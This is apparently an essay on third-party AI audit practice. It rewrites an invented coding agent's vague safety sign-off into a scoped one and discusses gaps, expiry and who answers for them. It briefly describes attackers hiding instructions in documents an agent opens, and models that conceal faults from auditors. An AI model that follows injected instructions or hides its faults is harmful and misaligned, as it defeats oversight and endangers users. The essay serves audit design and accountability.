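A completed checklist can still leave out something important. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but none about whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the correct answer to the checklist's question was "No". Bak-Coleman seems to have learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who looked only at that answer would not have known about them. The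 journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The detection rate is a larger omission for readers deciding how much to trust a clean result. Neither the letter's conditions nor the audit card's six main headings include it. Auditors could add it without waiting for a new standard, though Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting takes time that small organisations may not have. The best format is also unsettled. UK AISI describes a discussion in which participants thought report templates could be useful but had not decided how flexible they should be.

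### Rewriting a vague sign-off

The following sign-offs are invented. Suppose the specialist could not repair the three disputed pieces of attack code from the hypothetical coding agent, so the original count of four successes in 300 stands. The developer wants to announce that its agent was "independently audited and found safe". The auditor writes this instead:

> We tested the public chat product with the model version of 3 March and the filter settings in the annex. Between 3 and 14 March we made 300 attempts, all in English, to obtain working attack code, and four succeeded. We saw nothing to suggest that the product fails the developer's criterion of blocking at least 98 percent of such attempts, but a product that failed it by letting through 2.5 percent would still do this well about one time in eight. Our assurance level is AAL-1, the lowest of four. We read the filter's logs for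 those dates, but the developer declined to show us its training records. We relied, without checking, on its statements that it sells the same version we tested and that it did not train the model on our attempts. An outsider planted ten transcripts of misbehaviour, and we found nine. We do not know how often our methods find faults that a model conceals. We did not examine the version that connects to customers' tools, use by the developer's staff, other languages, or any risk except criminal hacking. This conclusion expires on 30 September. It ends earlier for any version that the developer trains further, connects to a tool or runs with different filter settings, and it ends altogether if either statement we relied on proves false. The developer's board and its chat customers may use it to judge protection against hacking requests in the chat product, but it does not approve the product's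 release.

In May the developer gives the chat agent access to customers' files and lets it run commands. The sign-off does not cover this new version, because the auditor typed all 300 attempts into a chat window and an attacker can now hide instructions in a document that the agent opens. A filter that reads only the user's request may miss them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and their results are a weak guide to agents with tools. Customers who keep the version without tools can still rely on the sign-off, as long as the developer does not change that version.

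In June the developer fine-tunes the model for a bank, training it further on the bank's own code. The sign-off still holds for the original version but doesn't cover the bank's, even though the filter is the same, because the 98 percent criterion depends on the model as well as the filter. Suppose the original model refused 240 of the 300 attempts by itself, and the filter stopped 56 of the other 60. If the fine-tuned model refuses only 150, the filter, at the same rate of success, stops 140 of the other 150 and lets 10 through. The product then blocks 96.7 percent of attempts and fails. Repeating the 300 attempts on the bank's version would show whether it meets the criterion.

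In July the developer's staff start using the original model without its filter and let it edit the company's own software. The sign-off still holds for the public chat product, which hasn't changed. But it never covered internal use, so a manager who tells staff that the model "passed its audit" is falsely reassuring them. Internal use needs a different kind of test, because the main danger is now what the model might do on its own.

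In assessing Codex-Max, METR assumed that OpenAI did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If OpenAI had removed that oversight, METR would have had to reconsider its conclusion, even if no customer had noticed a difference.

### Whether narrow wording helps anyone but the auditor

A sceptic could conclude that the rewritten sign-off mainly protects the auditor. A hospital that wants to connect the agent to its own software learns little from it except that nobody has checked this use. An auditor could even exclude everything difficult and issue an accurate report about almost nothing. The law may reward this if the sign-off is read clause by clause, since a plain exclusion can defeat a claim against the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment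 could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

The objection is right that careful wording doesn't make a system any safer. But the vague sign-off gave the hospital nothing to rely on either, and the hospital couldn't tell. With the limited version, the hospital can at least ask for the missing test or decide not to buy. To protect people who will never read an audit, though, the developer has to address each gap before release. The auditor should list the gaps, and the executive responsible for the release should assign each one to a named person.

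| Gap in the coding agent's audit | Who is responsible | What must happen before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to customers' tools | Head of product | An auditor tests it, or the developer leaves it switched off |
| Attempts in other languages | The auditor | The auditor repeats the attempts in the main languages of the product's users |
| Use by staff without the filter | Head of security | A separate review, or no such use |
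| Faults the model conceals | The executive who decides on release | Limits on what the agent can do without human approval |

Testing cannot yet rule out a concealed fault, so the developer can only limit the damage one could do. The executive should accept the remaining risk in writing and give reasons.

A developer could abuse this procedure by writing "risk accepted" beside every gap. The board committee should check the list before release, and the developer should publish it with the decision on each gap, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If an open gap could lead to many deaths, a regulator should decide instead. If no regulator or board is willing to hold back a release, the objection is largely correct, because the public gets an accurate list of dangers that nobody has to deal with.

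The contract should also control how the developer uses the audit in marketing. It could require the developer either to leave the audit out or to print an agreed statement in full: "In March an outside auditor made 300 attempts to get attack code from our chat product, and four succeeded. The auditor did not test the version that connects to your tools. This result expires on 30 September." If the developer shortens this to "independently audited", the auditor should be free to correct it publicly and withdraw the sign-off. A contract can't bind journalists, so the auditor should put the same three sentences at the top of its public summary, where reporters are most likely to see them.
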